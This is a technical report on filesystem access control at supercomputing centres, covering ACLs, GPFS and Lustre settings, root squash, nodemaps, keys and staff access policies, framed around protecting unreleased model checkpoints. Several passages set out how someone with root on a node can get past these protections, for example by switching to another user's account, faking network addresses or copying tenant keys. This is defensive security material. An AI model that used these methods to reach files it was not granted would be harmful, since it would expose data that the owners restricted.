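In CSCS's sharing guide, user1 owns a directory called `test`, whose permissions for "other" are `r-x`. The guide's first example gives user2 an access control list entry with `rw`, and the next, under a heading about removing user2's access, deletes that entry. The system then applies the directory's group permissions if user2 belongs to the group, and the "other" permissions if not. Both are `r-x`, so user2 can still list the directory and reach the files inside.

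In this example, user2 even gains access when the `rw` entry is removed. While user2 was on the list, that entry alone determined user2's access, and it lacks execute permission. User2 could see the names in `test` but not open anything, even though any unlisted user who could reach `test` could enter it. Without the entry, user2 has the same access as those unlisted users.

New user folders at CSCS are closed to other users, so a directory like `test` would normally sit inside a closed parent, which would keep user2 out with or without an entry on `test`. If the sharing ever worked, the parent must already be open, either to user2 by name or to everyone, and removing the entry from `test` does not close it. PDC's guide uses the same command on a directory whose "other" permissions are empty, so the person does lose access.

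### Ordered lists on GPFS

GPFS can use POSIX ACLs too, as well as ACLs from version 4 of NFS, a widely used protocol for sharing files over a network. IBM's *NFS V4 ACL administration*, which covers version 4.2 of the product, says a filesystem accepts both kinds by default. Each file has only one ACL, which can be of either kind, so two shards in the same directory can follow different rules.

An NFSv4 access control list is a sequence of entries that each allow or deny certain permissions to a user or group. Richter and Fields (2018), in *nfs4_acl(5)*, list 13 permissions for files, including one to change the list itself, so users other than the owner can have the right to give others access. The system reads the list from the top, and the first matching entry that covers a permission determines whether it is granted. The system denies any permission that no entry allows.

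The order of entries therefore matters, unlike in a POSIX ACL. Suppose the list on a shard denies read access to the group `students` and then allows it to `bigmodel`. A student who belongs to both groups cannot read the shard, but could if the two entries were swapped. Richter and Fields advise against deny entries in most cases because they cause this kind of confusion and are rarely needed.

In a POSIX ACL, "other" applies only to users not matched by an earlier step, but `EVERYONE@` in an NFSv4 list matches every user, named or not. The odd result in the CSCS example could not happen with an NFSv4 list, because removing an entry that allows access never gives a person more access. Removing Ravi's entry would leave him with whatever `EVERYONE@` allows.

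On GPFS, NFSv4 ACL entries on a directory have flags that set whether new files, new subdirectories or both inherit them, so there is no separate default ACL. IBM's *File system ACL* notes that inheritance happens only at creation, so later changes to the parent do not affect existing files. When a customer asked why the umask had no effect on files with inherited ACLs, the GPFS team replied in IBM's *NFS4 ACLs and umask on GPFS* (2017) that this was intended. An inherited ACL replaces the mode and umask as the basis for a new file's permissions. Inherited entries on GPFS can therefore override a program's request for mode 600, whereas on Lustre the same request still produces a file that only the owner can read.

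Since version 5.1.3, administrators have been able to choose whether GPFS ignores the umask in each fileset, a part of the directory tree managed as a unit. Dietrich (2023), in *Unexpected permissions with ACLs*, a message from the German research centre DESY to other GPFS administrators, quotes the manual's description of this setting. By default, GPFS still ignores the umask. With the other value, the requested mode and the umask determine the entries for the owner, the group and everyone, while named users and groups still inherit theirs.

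Another fileset setting controls `chmod`, and IBM's *mmchfileset command* lists four values for it. With `chmodOnly`, users can change permissions only through `chmod`, and with `setAclOnly` only through ACL commands. The default, `chmodAndSetAcl`, allows both, but running `chmod` on a file with an NFSv4 list replaces the list with plain mode bits. With `chmodAndUpdateAcl`, `chmod` updates the list to match the new mode.

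Anna's first mistake would therefore turn out differently under the default. Her `chmod 600` would delete Ravi's entry, and a later `chmod 640` would not restore it. But any program that calls `chmod` can also delete an access control list that a project set up. An older page, IBM's *Authorizing file protocol users*, advises administrators to prevent this with either `setAclOnly` or `chmodAndSetAcl`. According to the newer description, `chmodAndSetAcl` causes the overwriting, so anyone who followed the older advice should check what `chmod` does on their system.

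A directory can become readable by everyone even if its access control list is kept. A customer describes such a case in IBM Ideas Portal's *New Fileset Attribute to Ignore Special Owning Group and Everyone Permissions* (2022). A directory's list gave access to its owner, an administrators' group and a members' group, and gave nothing to everyone else. The owner then ran `chmod 755`. The named entries survived, but they no longer limited who could read the directory, because the list now also gave everyone read and execute permission. The customer could not block `chmod`, because many applications call it and would fail. Instead, the customer asked for GPFS to ignore the group and "everyone" bits when it checks access, as an older network filesystem, AFS, does. The portal's reply, in November 2023, was that this was not on the product's roadmap for the foreseeable future.

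It can also be hard to find out what an NFSv4 list contains. IBM's *GPFS exceptions and limitations to NFS V4 ACLs* says that machines accessing the files through a Linux NFS server can see only the mode bits. It also says that GPFS does not support NFSv4's audit and alarm entries, which on some other servers can record each attempt to read a file. In March 2026, *Nfsv4 ACLs*, a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposed giving client machines information about ACLs that the protocol had never provided, and called the omission a protocol defect.

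### Sharing with people who have no account

An ACL can name only users and groups that exist on the system. To exchange data with anyone else, many research centres use Globus, a file transfer service run by the University of Chicago. A centre connects its filesystem to Globus as a collection that its account holders can log in to. If the centre permits it, an account holder can turn one of their directories into a guest collection and choose who may read it. Recipients log in with an outside account, such as one from their university. The owner can also open the collection to all Globus users or to the public.

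When Ravi downloads a shard from Anna's guest collection, the Globus server at the centre reads the file under Anna's local account. Because Anna owns the file, the filesystem grants the request at step 1. Ravi is not in the file's ACL, so `getfacl` does not show his access. `chmod 600` does not stop him either, so Anna has to remove his permission in Globus. She can also share other people's files that she can read, such as a colleague's checkpoints, through a guest collection in the project directory.

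The centre has more control over guest collections than over ordinary ACLs. It can turn them off, allow them only for certain users, or restrict them to certain paths. A centre whose machine holds unreleased models could sensibly allow guest collections in an area for public datasets and forbid them on scratch and in project space. That prevents casual sharing, but anyone who can read a checkpoint can still copy it out with an ordinary transfer program.

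GPFS systems can also export a directory over SMB, the protocol Windows uses for shared folders. Each export has its own access list, which admits all users by default. IBM says a user must be allowed by both this list and the file's own access list. An administrator who keeps the default export list therefore relies entirely on file permissions.

### Lincoln Laboratory's enforced limits

Every mistake described so far depends on discretionary access control, the rule that lets a file's owner decide who else can use it. A centre can try to train its users better, or it can limit the access they can grant.

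In *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), Prout, Reuther and colleagues argue for enforced limits on sharing. They run the supercomputers of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. They point out that nearly everyone on a supercomputer writes code but few users are trained programmers, that early versions of research code have no security built in, and that a new class of students arrives at universities every autumn. They consider it unrealistic to fix all that software and train all those people, so they changed the system to stop users sharing data except by deliberately using an approved project group.

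In this design, as at NERSC, each user's default group contains only that user. Root owns every home directory and assigns it to the user's default group. Users can enter their home directories as members of that group, but they cannot change the permissions because they are not the owners. The command that undid Anna's protection in the previous section, `chmod 755` on her personal directory, would therefore fail.

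Sharing goes through approved groups, each with one or more "data stewards", who are usually project leaders. A steward approves every addition and removal, and is responsible for what the group stores and what its members do with it.

Users could still leave files open in shared places such as `/tmp`, where every account can write. Lincoln Laboratory closed this gap by patching the Linux kernel to apply a security mask, or smask, which stops ordinary users from giving any permissions to "other". It works like a umask of 007, except that users cannot change it and it also applies to `chmod`. If Anna runs `chmod 644` on a shard, she gets 640, and 755 on a directory becomes 750.

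Users could otherwise get around this with ACLs, so the patches restrict those too. Users can grant access only to group members, and they cannot add an entry for a group they do not belong to. Anna could not add Ravi to a shard's ACL until a data steward had admitted him to an approved group.

Lustre needed a separate fix because its code read the user's umask directly instead of using the standard kernel function that the smask patch modifies. New files on Lustre, where a training system keeps its checkpoints, could have been created without the mask. Prout and colleagues changed Lustre to use the standard function, and the Lustre project merged the change.

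Some files have to be open to everyone, and the paper gives datasets, compilers and AI models as examples. Selected support staff can run a tool called `smask_relax`, which starts a session with a mask of 002. In that session they can give all users read and execute permission, but not write permission. The usual mask applies again once they leave. A team that wants to share a finished model with all users therefore needs help from one of these staff, which makes it less likely that a model becomes public by accident.

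Lincoln Laboratory also limits sharing outside the filesystem. Job schedulers often show all users the names and working directories of each other's jobs, which would reveal where a training run keeps its files. The laboratory hides this information, along with other users' processes and command lines. A user could also get around file permissions by starting a web server that serves checkpoints over the internal network. The laboratory's firewall permits connections only between programs that belong to the same user, unless a project group opts to allow others.

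### A milder version at NCSA

Hydro, a system at NCSA in Illinois, uses some of the same ideas without the kernel patch. NCSA says it changed the defaults because users were opening directories more widely than they intended. New files now get mode 600 instead of 644, and users cannot change the ACLs of the top-level home and project directories.

Root owns each home directory, as at Lincoln Laboratory, but a named ACL entry gives the user access. `ls` therefore prints `drwxrwx---+` for a directory that only one ordinary user can enter. Project directories override the strict umask and make new files group-readable, so everyone in the project can read a checkpoint saved there.

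A user who wants to let someone else into their home directory has to file a request. An administrator then either adds an access control list entry for that person or sets the top directory to an effective 701, which lets every account pass through it and use the files below as their permissions allow. Before making the change, the administrator checks whether the user has set a looser umask that would expose other files. After that, users can manage the subdirectories themselves. NCSA still allows `chmod` but recommends `setfacl`, which can grant access to one person.

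| What the user tries | Typical Lustre system | NCSA Hydro | Lincoln Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| `chmod 755` on their home directory | Opens it | Fails, root owns it | Fails, root owns it |
| `chmod 644` on a file inside it | Works, and exposes the file if the path is open | Works, but the closed home directory still protects the file | Becomes 640 |
| An ACL entry that lets an outsider into their home directory | Works | Needs a request to staff | Fails |
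| A copy of a checkpoint in another project they belong to | Works | Works | Works |

Hydro's protection depends mostly on the closed top directory. Once an administrator has set that directory to 701, a careless `chmod` further down exposes files as it would elsewhere. Lincoln Laboratory's mask would still prevent this. Neither system stops a member of two projects from copying data between them, because that user is allowed to share files in both.

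### Costs and why few centres do this

The main drawback is that sharing becomes slower and less convenient. On an ordinary system, Anna can give Ravi read access to one checkpoint in a few seconds. At Lincoln Laboratory, a steward must first add him to a group, and unless the project has set up a small group for the purpose, he gets access to far more than one checkpoint. A strict limit on individual sharing can therefore push people towards larger groups.

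A centre that wants the mask also has to run a modified kernel, carry the change through every update, and check that each filesystem applies the mask, which Lustre at first did not. Another difficulty is that research software relies on `chmod`, as the GPFS customer's complaint shows. Lincoln Laboratory's mask probably causes less trouble than a complete ban, because it only blocks permissions for outsiders.

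Commercial products have not solved this problem. Prout and colleagues say that earlier systems with mandatory controls divided a supercomputer into a few large zones, often with separate networks or nodes, and could not handle thousands of users and project groups. Few centres bought these systems, which made them hard to sell and support. Seagate's ClusterStor Secure Data Appliance, for example, is no longer sold.

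Public centres also have less reason to enforce limits on sharing. A defence laboratory has to separate people by what they need to know, while a national research machine exists partly so that scientists can work together. CSC advises its users to leave files open to colleagues. None of the other centres in this and the previous section describes a mask that users cannot override. Oak Ridge and Livermore come closest, because they automatically reset permissions on some directories.

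## Root access on a node and how the filesystem limits it

File modes and access control lists restrict ordinary accounts, but root, the administrator account, normally bypasses them. Some staff and services at every computing centre need root, and other people can get it through a software flaw. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-31431 describes a flaw in the Linux kernel that could let a local user with few privileges become root. Supercomputer users already run their own programs on the nodes, so they have the local access that such a flaw requires.

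Root access on a compute node does not give a user root access on the storage servers. Which stored files the user can read depends on which machine checks permissions and how that machine identifies the user.

### How Lustre identifies the user

*Lustre & Security*, a talk by one of the filesystem's developers (Buisson, 2019), explains that Lustre's metadata server enforces file permissions. Suppose Anna's Unix user number is 1001. When her program opens a checkpoint, the compute node's kernel sends that number with the request, and the metadata server checks the number against the file's owner, group and access control list. By default, the server has no other evidence that the request comes from Anna.

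This works for ordinary users because the kernel doesn't let Ravi send requests under Anna's user ID. Root controls the kernel and can start a process as any user without a password. The metadata server can look up group memberships in its own database, which stops a client from supplying false ones, but a client that sends Anna's user ID still gets her groups. Enforcing the permissions on her files therefore depends on the kernel of every node that mounts the filesystem.

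An intruder with root access may not have to pose as Anna. According to the Lustre Wiki, root on any client can read, change or delete any file unless administrators have set up root squash, described below.

The documented checks by the object storage servers, which supply the file's contents, are narrower. Intel's *Lustre Software Release 2.x Operations Manual* (2017) says these servers check the remaining storage quota before writing data. They can also require a client to authenticate its connection. The documentation does not describe them checking a read request against the file's mode or the permissions of its parent directories, both of which the metadata server stores. They appear to rely on the metadata server to give a file's layout only to clients that are allowed to read the file.

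*Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) lists a change that would let the object storage servers check more. From version 2.17 or later, Lustre labels each stored piece of a file with its owner, group and project numbers, so that a server can compare them with the range of numbers assigned to the client. This could catch a request from another project's machines, but not one from an unauthorized user on the project's own machines.

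### Trust between GPFS nodes

GPFS has no separate metadata servers to make access decisions. According to IBM's *Remote user access to a GPFS file system*, the software uses user and group numbers for ownership and access control, and relies on each person having the same numbers on every node of a cluster. *Secure Storage Architectures*, a 2015 review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory by Aderholdt, Caldwell and colleagues, adds that GPFS authenticates clusters to each other but leaves user authentication to each node's operating system.

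IBM offers root squash only for access from other clusters, so root on any node of the cluster that owns the filesystem can read every unencrypted file on it. IBM also requires that root on an administration node be able to log in to all the other nodes without a password, either as root or through an ordinary account that then runs commands with root privileges. Someone who takes over an administration node could therefore take over the whole cluster.

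A centre can instead put its compute nodes in a separate cluster that mounts the filesystem remotely. The two clusters exchange public keys, and the owning cluster grants access to each filesystem separately. The owning cluster can also make access read-only or map remote root to another user ID (root squash), but root squash is off by default, according to IBM's *mmauth command* documentation.

These restrictions are weaker against root than they look. In IBM's *multicluster security* (2017), the GPFS team told a customer, in a case about a read-only mount, that authentication with the cluster's private key is the only check on individual messages between clusters. Ordinary users cannot read that key, but root on the remote cluster can, and might be able to construct messages that get around the other restrictions.

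Since version 5.1.4, administrators have also been able to limit which filesets a remote cluster can see. A practitioner's post, *GPFS encryption with multiple remote tenants*, points out that the remote nodes enforce this limit, so a rogue node could ignore it. IBM's *Fileset access control for remote clusters* says the limit is not a hard security boundary and that the owning cluster's administrator must fully trust root on the remote cluster. IBM's guide to sharing one storage system among customers repeats that warning, although its introduction promises "secure, logical separation".

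### Root squash

Root squash makes the filesystem treat root on a client as an unprivileged user. The metadata server replaces user ID 0 (root) with another ID, such as 65534, which conventionally belongs to the account `nobody`. If root on a compute node tries to open Anna's checkpoint, which has mode 600, the server treats the request as coming from `nobody` and refuses it.

A root user squashed to `nobody` can still read anything that is open to every account, including a checkpoint with mode 644 below open directories. Google Cloud's *IP-based access control*, which documents a hosted Lustre service, says the squashed user keeps read and execute access by default.

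Root can also switch to Anna's account and open the file under number 1001, which the server does not squash. Root squash therefore stops a careless administrator's script from deleting the whole filesystem and protects files that belong to root, but it does little to stop a deliberate thief from reading users' files. *Multicluster UID Mapping* (Raimbach, 2014), a message from a GPFS administrator at Oxford, describes a cluster that mapped remote root to user 99. Raimbach considered this fine for blocking remote root, but noted that untrusted users sometimes had root on the remote cluster.

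Google Cloud leaves root squash off on new filesystems, and according to AWS's *Lustre root squash*, so does Amazon's hosted Lustre service. Root squash can break legitimate software, which is one reason to leave it off. In January 2025 a Lustre administrator, Thomas, traced failed jobs to the daemon that Slurm, a widely used scheduler, runs as root on each compute node. With root squash on, the daemon accessed the filesystem as user 99 and could not enter output directories that were closed to other users. Opening those directories to everyone would let the jobs run, but it would also remove the protection that many checkpoints get from a closed parent directory.

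### Nodemaps

A nodemap is a set of Lustre rules for a group of clients. It lists the clients' network addresses, which Lustre calls network identifiers (NIDs), and defines how Lustre treats the user IDs they send. Lustre's developers created nodemaps so that sites with clashing user IDs could share a filesystem, and later extended them to keep the sites' files separate.

When a client mounts the filesystem, Lustre assigns it to the nodemap whose address range contains the client's NID, or to the default nodemap if no range matches. If the nodemap's `admin` property is set to 1, root on the client keeps its root privileges on the filesystem. If `trusted` is set to 1, Lustre keeps all other user IDs as the client sends them. The storage servers and the machines that administrators work from need both properties set to 1.

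In current Lustre, a user number from a client goes through these steps:

1. If it is 0, Lustre keeps it when `admin` is 1 and squashes it otherwise.
2. If it is any other number, Lustre keeps it when `trusted` is 1 or when the nodemap does not map user numbers at all.
3. Otherwise, Lustre looks for a mapping. With the entry `530:11000`, for example, user 530 on the client becomes user 11000 on the filesystem.
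4. If there is no mapping, Lustre squashes the number, or refuses access altogether if the property `deny_unknown` is set.

Lustre 2.17 also lets administrators set an offset, which it adds to the ID numbers it stores. With an offset of 100,000, client user 1001 becomes user 101,001 on the filesystem. Offset ranges cannot overlap, so two projects never share an ID by accident.

A nodemap can also restrict its clients to part of the directory tree, which Lustre, like GPFS, calls a fileset. A client that requests the whole filesystem gets only its fileset, which appears as the root directory. Lustre enforces this restriction on its servers, whereas GPFS enforces its limit on the client. In 2015, Aderholdt and colleagues called the lack of this restriction in Lustre a significant gap, because it left little protection once an intruder became root on any client. Lustre added the restriction in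 version 2.9. In version 2.17, a nodemap can have several filesets, some of them read-only, so a training team could get write access to its own directory and read access to a shared dataset.

### Two projects on one filesystem

The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026*, a talk at that year's Lustre user meeting, gives a full configuration for version 2.17. It calls each group of users with its own machines and directory a tenant. Suppose one tenant is Anna's project, bigmodel, and the other is a climate research group. With the talk's address and number ranges, the setup looks like this:

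| | bigmodel | Climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Visible directory | `/tenants/bigmodel` | `/tenants/climate` |
| Client addresses | 10.100.101.0 to 255 | 10.100.102.0 to 255 |
| Numbers on the filesystem | 100,000 to 199,999 | 200,000 to 299,999 |
| Root on a client becomes | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| User 1001 on a client becomes | 101,001 (Anna) | 201,001 (someone else) |

The switches keep each tenant's nodes on a separate virtual network. Only the storage servers and administrators' machines can access the whole directory tree, and the default nodemap blocks all other mounts.

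Suppose an intruder becomes root on one of the climate group's nodes and tries to read Anna's checkpoints. The next table shows what happens under increasingly strict settings. The last column adds a secret key for each tenant, which the next part explains.

| What the intruder tries | No limits | Root squash only | Nodemap with fileset and offset | Nodemap and tenant key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a mode 600 shard as root | Works | Refused | Cannot reach it | Cannot reach it |
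| Switches to user 1001 first | Works | Works | Becomes 201,001 and cannot reach it | Same |
| Mounts the whole filesystem | Works | Works | Gets only the climate directory | Same |
| Takes an address from bigmodel's range | Not needed | Not needed | Works if the network lets the address through | Refused without bigmodel's key |

The nodemap offers much less protection against an intruder with root on one of bigmodel's own nodes. The talk's configuration lets each tenant's root manage permissions inside the tenant's directory, so the intruder can read every checkpoint in bigmodel's directory, including those that Anna has restricted to a smaller group. Even if the administrators squashed root, the intruder could still switch to Anna's account and read her checkpoints.

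The talk's diagrams show each tenant restricted to its own directory, but its list of commands omits the one that sets this restriction. Lustre applies no directory restriction to a nodemap without a fileset, as Vef and Buisson explain. An administrator who copied only the printed commands would therefore give the two tenants separate user numbers but let each of them see the other's directory.

### Keys and Kerberos

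A nodemap relies on each client's address being genuine. In a 2019 talk, Buisson said that a nodemap with a fileset is enough if users cannot become root on the clients, because then they cannot change the addresses. If they can be root, for example inside their own virtual machines, the servers need stronger proof of which machine is connecting. The talk's alternative is to send each tenant's traffic over its own virtual network to routers in front of the storage servers, so that a false address should not get through.

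Public supercomputers mostly rely on users not having root access. A kernel flaw like the one described at the start of this section can suddenly give users that access, with no visible change in the nodemap settings.

Lustre offers two ways to authenticate a machine. One is a shared-secret key, which administrators generate for each tenant and install on the servers and on that tenant's clients. When a client connects, it uses its key to compute a code. The server looks up the nodemap for the client's address and checks the code against that nodemap's key. If a climate node has taken one of bigmodel's addresses, its code won't match bigmodel's key, and the server refuses the connection.

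Only machines need this key, so it doesn't identify the person using them. Someone with root access on a bigmodel node can still switch to Anna's account. The node needs the key to mount the filesystem, so they can probably copy that too.

Kerberos requires separate credentials for every client machine and every user. A central server issues tickets, which are temporary cryptographic proofs of identity, so a request under user number 1001 no longer passes as Anna's without her ticket. Someone with root on a node could usually still take the tickets of people who have sessions there, but would not get access to the files of the supercomputer's other users.

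Kerberos is also more work to run, because the centre has to operate the ticket server and users need valid tickets for as long as their jobs run, which can be months for a training run. In 2015 Aderholdt and colleagues described Lustre's Kerberos support as being in some disrepair. In 2019 Buisson presented it as available, with shared keys as the easier choice for sites that could not run Kerberos.

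Lustre can also require clients to run a particular SELinux policy. SELinux is the part of the Linux kernel that enforces rules on what each program may do, and it can restrict even root. The client sends the servers a short description of its policy, and the servers refuse access if it differs from the expected one. This helps against misconfigured nodes, but an intruder who has taken over the kernel could probably still send the expected description, because the client itself produces it.

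NVIDIA combined several of these methods on Cambridge-1, a British supercomputer for life sciences with 80 multi-GPU machines. Traill (2022), in *Cambridge-1*, reports that each tenant got a nodemap, a fileset and a shared key. The team decided against encrypting network traffic by default because encryption reduced throughput by 30% to 70%. Instead, they set up the network so that client nodes could reach the storage servers but not each other.

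With this combination, authentication also sometimes caused mounts to hang. If the team added a node to a nodemap, removed it and added it again in quick succession, Lustre did not guarantee the order of the changes, so the node could end up in the nodemap or outside it. A node that should have lost access to a tenant's files might have kept it. NVIDIA's engineers wrote a queue that waited for each change to take effect before sending the next one for the same node.

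### Replacing network addresses

Traill concluded that servers should not identify clients by address when keys are available, because anyone with root on a client can easily fake its address. Buisson had described the same limitation in 2024, saying that a fileset guarantees isolation as long as the servers can trust the clients' addresses.

*Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) proposes identifying clients by their keys rather than by their addresses. Today a server finds the nodemap from the client's address and then checks the key. Under the proposal, the client would send a hash (a short fingerprint) of its nodemap's name, and the server would use the hash to choose which key to check against. A client that sends the hash for another nodemap would fail the check because it doesn't have that nodemap's key. Administrators would no longer have to update address lists when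 nodes move between tenants, and they could cut off a tenant by removing its key from the servers.

The change would make a stolen key more useful. At present, the key works only with an address from the right range, but the new scheme would accept it from any machine that can reach the servers over the network, unless administrators had banned that machine's address. In 2025 the work was unfinished and did not support Kerberos. In 2026 the Lustre Collective listed it among the improvements planned for version 2.18 or later.

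Wang's *Managed Lustre*, also from the 2026 meeting, proposes a scheme that deals more directly with root. A client presents an identity token when it mounts the filesystem, and the metadata server has an outside service verify it. Lustre then ties the session to one project number. Whenever the client requests a file, the server compares that number with the file's own and refuses access if they differ, regardless of what the client reports. Root inside a container could not bypass this check, because the check runs on the server.

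To keep the filesystem fast, Wang's design verifies the token only when the connection is set up and neither signs nor encrypts later messages. It also refreshes access rules in the background, so a withdrawn permission could remain in effect for a short time. Wang expects the scheme to be in a 2.18 release. The scheme would separate projects but not users within a project, so someone with root on one of bigmodel's nodes could still read all of bigmodel's checkpoints.

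In its documentation, Google Cloud calls its address-based checks for root squash "best effort" and says they are not intended as a security guarantee. It advises customers to rely mainly on firewall rules and on preventing users from becoming root. It also advises them to disable IP forwarding, which lets a machine send traffic under another address. This guidance covers Google's own service, but Lustre's nodemaps have the same weakness when they identify clients by address alone.

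### How much tenants share

The Lustre Collective compares three ways of dividing a system between tenants:

| Model | How it separates tenants | Stated strengths | Stated weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers on shared nodes | All nodes mount one filesystem, and software shows each container only its own directory | Easy to add and remove tenants | Isolation depends entirely on the container software |
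| Separate nodes, shared filesystem | Each tenant has its own nodes, nodemap and fileset | Flexible, and secure if the networks are well separated | Strong authentication is optional |
| Separate filesystems | Each tenant has its own nodes and its own filesystem | Strong isolation of data and performance | Needs much more infrastructure, and capacity is harder to change |

According to the talk, both shared-filesystem models also have the problem that one tenant's heavy traffic can slow down the others, and neither keeps data strongly private without encryption.

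Where containers separate tenants, an intruder who breaks out of one and becomes root on the node can reach every tenant's Lustre directories, because the node mounts them all. The same risk exists on a conventional supercomputer that mounts one unrestricted filesystem on every node and separates users only by file permissions.

Giving tenants separate nodes works best when each node stays with one tenant. On a public machine, the scheduler may give a node to bigmodel at noon and to the climate group at one. Each time, the node's address would have to move to another nodemap, which took about 2.6 seconds in Traill's example. Lustre 2.17 adds temporary nodemaps that cover only one job's nodes and can normally only tighten the rules of the permanent nodemap above them. These temporary nodemaps disappear when a server restarts, so a system that relies on them has to recreate them before the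 job's nodes fall back to looser rules.

Changing the nodemap does not remove an intruder from the node. If someone becomes root during a climate job and leaves a hidden program running, that program will have access to bigmodel's directory once the node is reassigned. IBM Ideas' *REST API should support managing fileset access control for remote mounts* (2023) is a GPFS customer's request for a way to deal with this. The customer wanted to protect groups of users from each other, even from root, by rebooting the cluster between groups and changing both its visible filesets and its encryption keys. With this approach, the whole cluster serves only one group at a time. IBM says version 6.0 provides the interfaces for it.

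For GPFS, IBM similarly recommends a separate filesystem for each tenant where strong security matters, and filesets where there are many tenants. A storage cluster can have at most 256 filesystems, and in version 6.0 the fileset limits work for only 31 remote clusters per filesystem, so neither method could separate thousands of projects on a national machine. A centre could still give one sensitive project its own filesystem, as Oak Ridge does for health data and export-controlled research, and leave everyone else on the shared one.

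### Published flaws

Software errors can also expose files that the settings should protect. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2025-36104 reports that in GPFS versions 5.2.3.0 and 5.2.3.1, files created or changed through SMB could inherit the wrong permissions, which let a logged-in user read other people's data. IBM has released a fix, but it may not correct permissions already stored with files, so a centre that shared checkpoints through SMB would need to check those files' permissions.

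Another GPFS defect let a remote cluster keep reading a fileset after an administrator had removed it from the cluster's list of allowed filesets. IBM fixed this in version 5.2.3.1, which still had the SMB flaw. A centre that had withdrawn a partner's access to a training project might not have known that the partner could still read the data.

stack.watch's *IBM Storage Scale*, a list of known vulnerabilities, added two more in November 2026. CVE-2026-14469 lets a logged-in user read and change filesets beyond their control, and CVE-2026-14437 lets a remote attacker view arbitrary files on the system. Both affect versions 5.2.3.0 to 5.2.3.9 and version 6.0.1.0, so centres running those versions need a later one.

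Lustre has had access-control errors too, including the one, since corrected, that let new files escape Lincoln Laboratory's security mask.

IBM warns that when several clusters share one GPFS system, some security fixes work only after the storage servers and every tenant's cluster have been updated. Each tenant's administrators decide when to update their own cluster.

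## Administrators, support staff and automated services

Under OLCF's policy, users at Oak Ridge are responsible for setting appropriate access controls on their data, but OLCF employees and authorised vendor staff with root privileges have access to all data, and the employees can also log in as other users. Anna can therefore stop every colleague in bigmodel from reading a checkpoint, but she cannot stop the people who run Orion from reading it.

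OLCF restricts what these people do with the data more than whether they look at it. They generally do not discuss it with unauthorised people or give access to anyone except the file's Unix owner. OLCF makes exceptions when the owner asks for a change of ownership, or when staff suspect misuse, a crime or a security violation. UT-Battelle, which runs the laboratory for the US Department of Energy, reserves the right to open any file without telling the user and to pass the contents to investigators. It keeps this right for three years after a user's access ends.

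### What each job requires

| Role | Source of access | What the work needs | Could it expose the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and storage administrators | Root on nodes or storage servers | Mostly metadata and logs, and file contents for some faults | Yes |
| Backup operators | A backup program with root privileges, and the copies it makes | Contents, though nobody has to look at them | Yes, in areas the centre backs up |
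| User-support staff | Root, or the ability to act as the user | Scripts and error messages, and sometimes the file that causes a fault | Yes |
| Vendor engineers | Administrative rights from the centre, or logs that staff send them | Mostly logs, measurements and test programs | Only with administrative rights |
| Purge and reporting scanners | A program with root privileges | Metadata | Yes, if someone misuses the program or its account |
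| Job prologs | A script that runs on a node before each job, usually as root | Usually neither | Yes, if someone alters the script |

Only backups routinely require reading file contents, and many centres do not back up scratch. LUMI (2026) does not back up user data in home, project or scratch areas, so its backup operators should have no copies of checkpoints stored there.

A scanner needs only names, sizes and dates, but it has to enter closed directories to collect them. On Linux, the privilege that lets a process list any closed directory also lets it read any closed file, so a centre cannot use this privilege to give a scanner access to metadata alone.

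Job prologs, which are scripts that run before a job starts, can also have more access than their task requires. Coles and colleagues describe one that CSCS used on Alps to check that at least 90% of a node's GPU memory was available before a job could start there. This check does not need the model's files, but Slurm normally runs prologs as root, so anyone who can edit one can run commands as root on every node that uses it.

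### When staff may open files

NERSC says that root administrators can open or copy every file on its systems. The consultants who help users can assume a user's identity, and vendor support staff may have administrative privileges. Administrators generally use these powers only when a user asks or when they suspect a problem.

NERSC treats a request for help as explicit permission for staff to view the user's files if they think that would help. If Anna reports that her run won't restart, staff can view her files without her naming a checkpoint or agreeing to each inspection. A consultant who assumes her identity would normally also get access to her other projects' files.

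Two German centres set stricter conditions. LRZ's general rules of use (*Benutzungsrichtlinien für Informationsverarbeitungssysteme*) allow staff to inspect user files only when strictly necessary to fix a current fault or to investigate and stop misuse. Staff must document every inspection and inform the user promptly once it has served its purpose. The *Terms of use* (2025) of MPCDF, the Max Planck Society's computing centre, contain much the same rule.

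In Japan, staff at RIKEN R-CCS, which operates the supercomputer Fugaku, open users' files only when they need to for troubleshooting or improving the system, and they check with the user first, according to the center's *Guidelines for users' data stored on the supercomputer Fugaku* (2020). AIST's *Terms of Use for the Shared High-Performance Computer, ABCI* (2018), which cover the institute's own research units, require the explicit consent of the project's responsible user, except for legal demands and for contractors who operate the system. Those contractors must follow the same rules on handling data.

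LUMI's conditions are broader. Users who accept its terms of use give LUMI (2026) the right to access their content for purposes that include monitoring for intrusions, copying or moving data, and reproducing faults. If a program crashes while loading a checkpoint, staff might load the same checkpoint to reproduce the fault. LUMI promises to keep user content confidential as far as the law permits, but its terms do not require staff to notify users of each inspection.

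CSCS forbids people to use data from other accounts without the principal investigator's consent. Its *User Regulations* have no clause on inspection by staff, although they also bind users to ETH Zurich's acceptable-use policy. Under the Institute of Science Tokyo's *Storage Service Terms and Conditions*, staff who come across confidential user data while running the service may not use it for anything else without consent.

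Staff can also give other people access to a user's files. Under LRZ's *Richtlinien zur Nutzung der Filesysteme und des Tapearchives* (2018), project managers can have staff override file permissions, as at the Swedish centres. If the centre cannot reach the project manager for four weeks, this right passes to the head of the institution that applied for the project. In urgent cases, it passes without the four-week wait. OLCF generally refuses to override members' permissions for a PI, but it can reassign files in Member Work to another user at the PI's request. Once someone's account is deleted, OLCF may also transfer their data to people on "the same or similar project", which could give another team access to an unreleased model.

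### What names and sizes reveal

Many centres keep file metadata in a database so that they can find old or large files without searching the whole filesystem each time. Robinhood, from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), is a widely used tool for this. *RobinHood Policy Engine* (Leibovici, 2011) lists the file properties that Robinhood's rules can use, including path, owner, size, and times of modification and access. After a first scan, Robinhood can follow Lustre's changelog, a running record of changes to files, and update the database almost immediately.

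The Robinhood database makes a training run easy to find. In a 2013 Lustre User Group example, a search by owner for files over 1 GB took 20 seconds among 40 million entries. Version 3.2, released in 2025, added support for project numbers (Courrier, *Robinhood 4*, 2025). Purging can also leave lists of paths outside the database, because centres generally scan the filesystem and compile a "hit list" before deleting anything, according to CUG, the Cray supercomputer user group.

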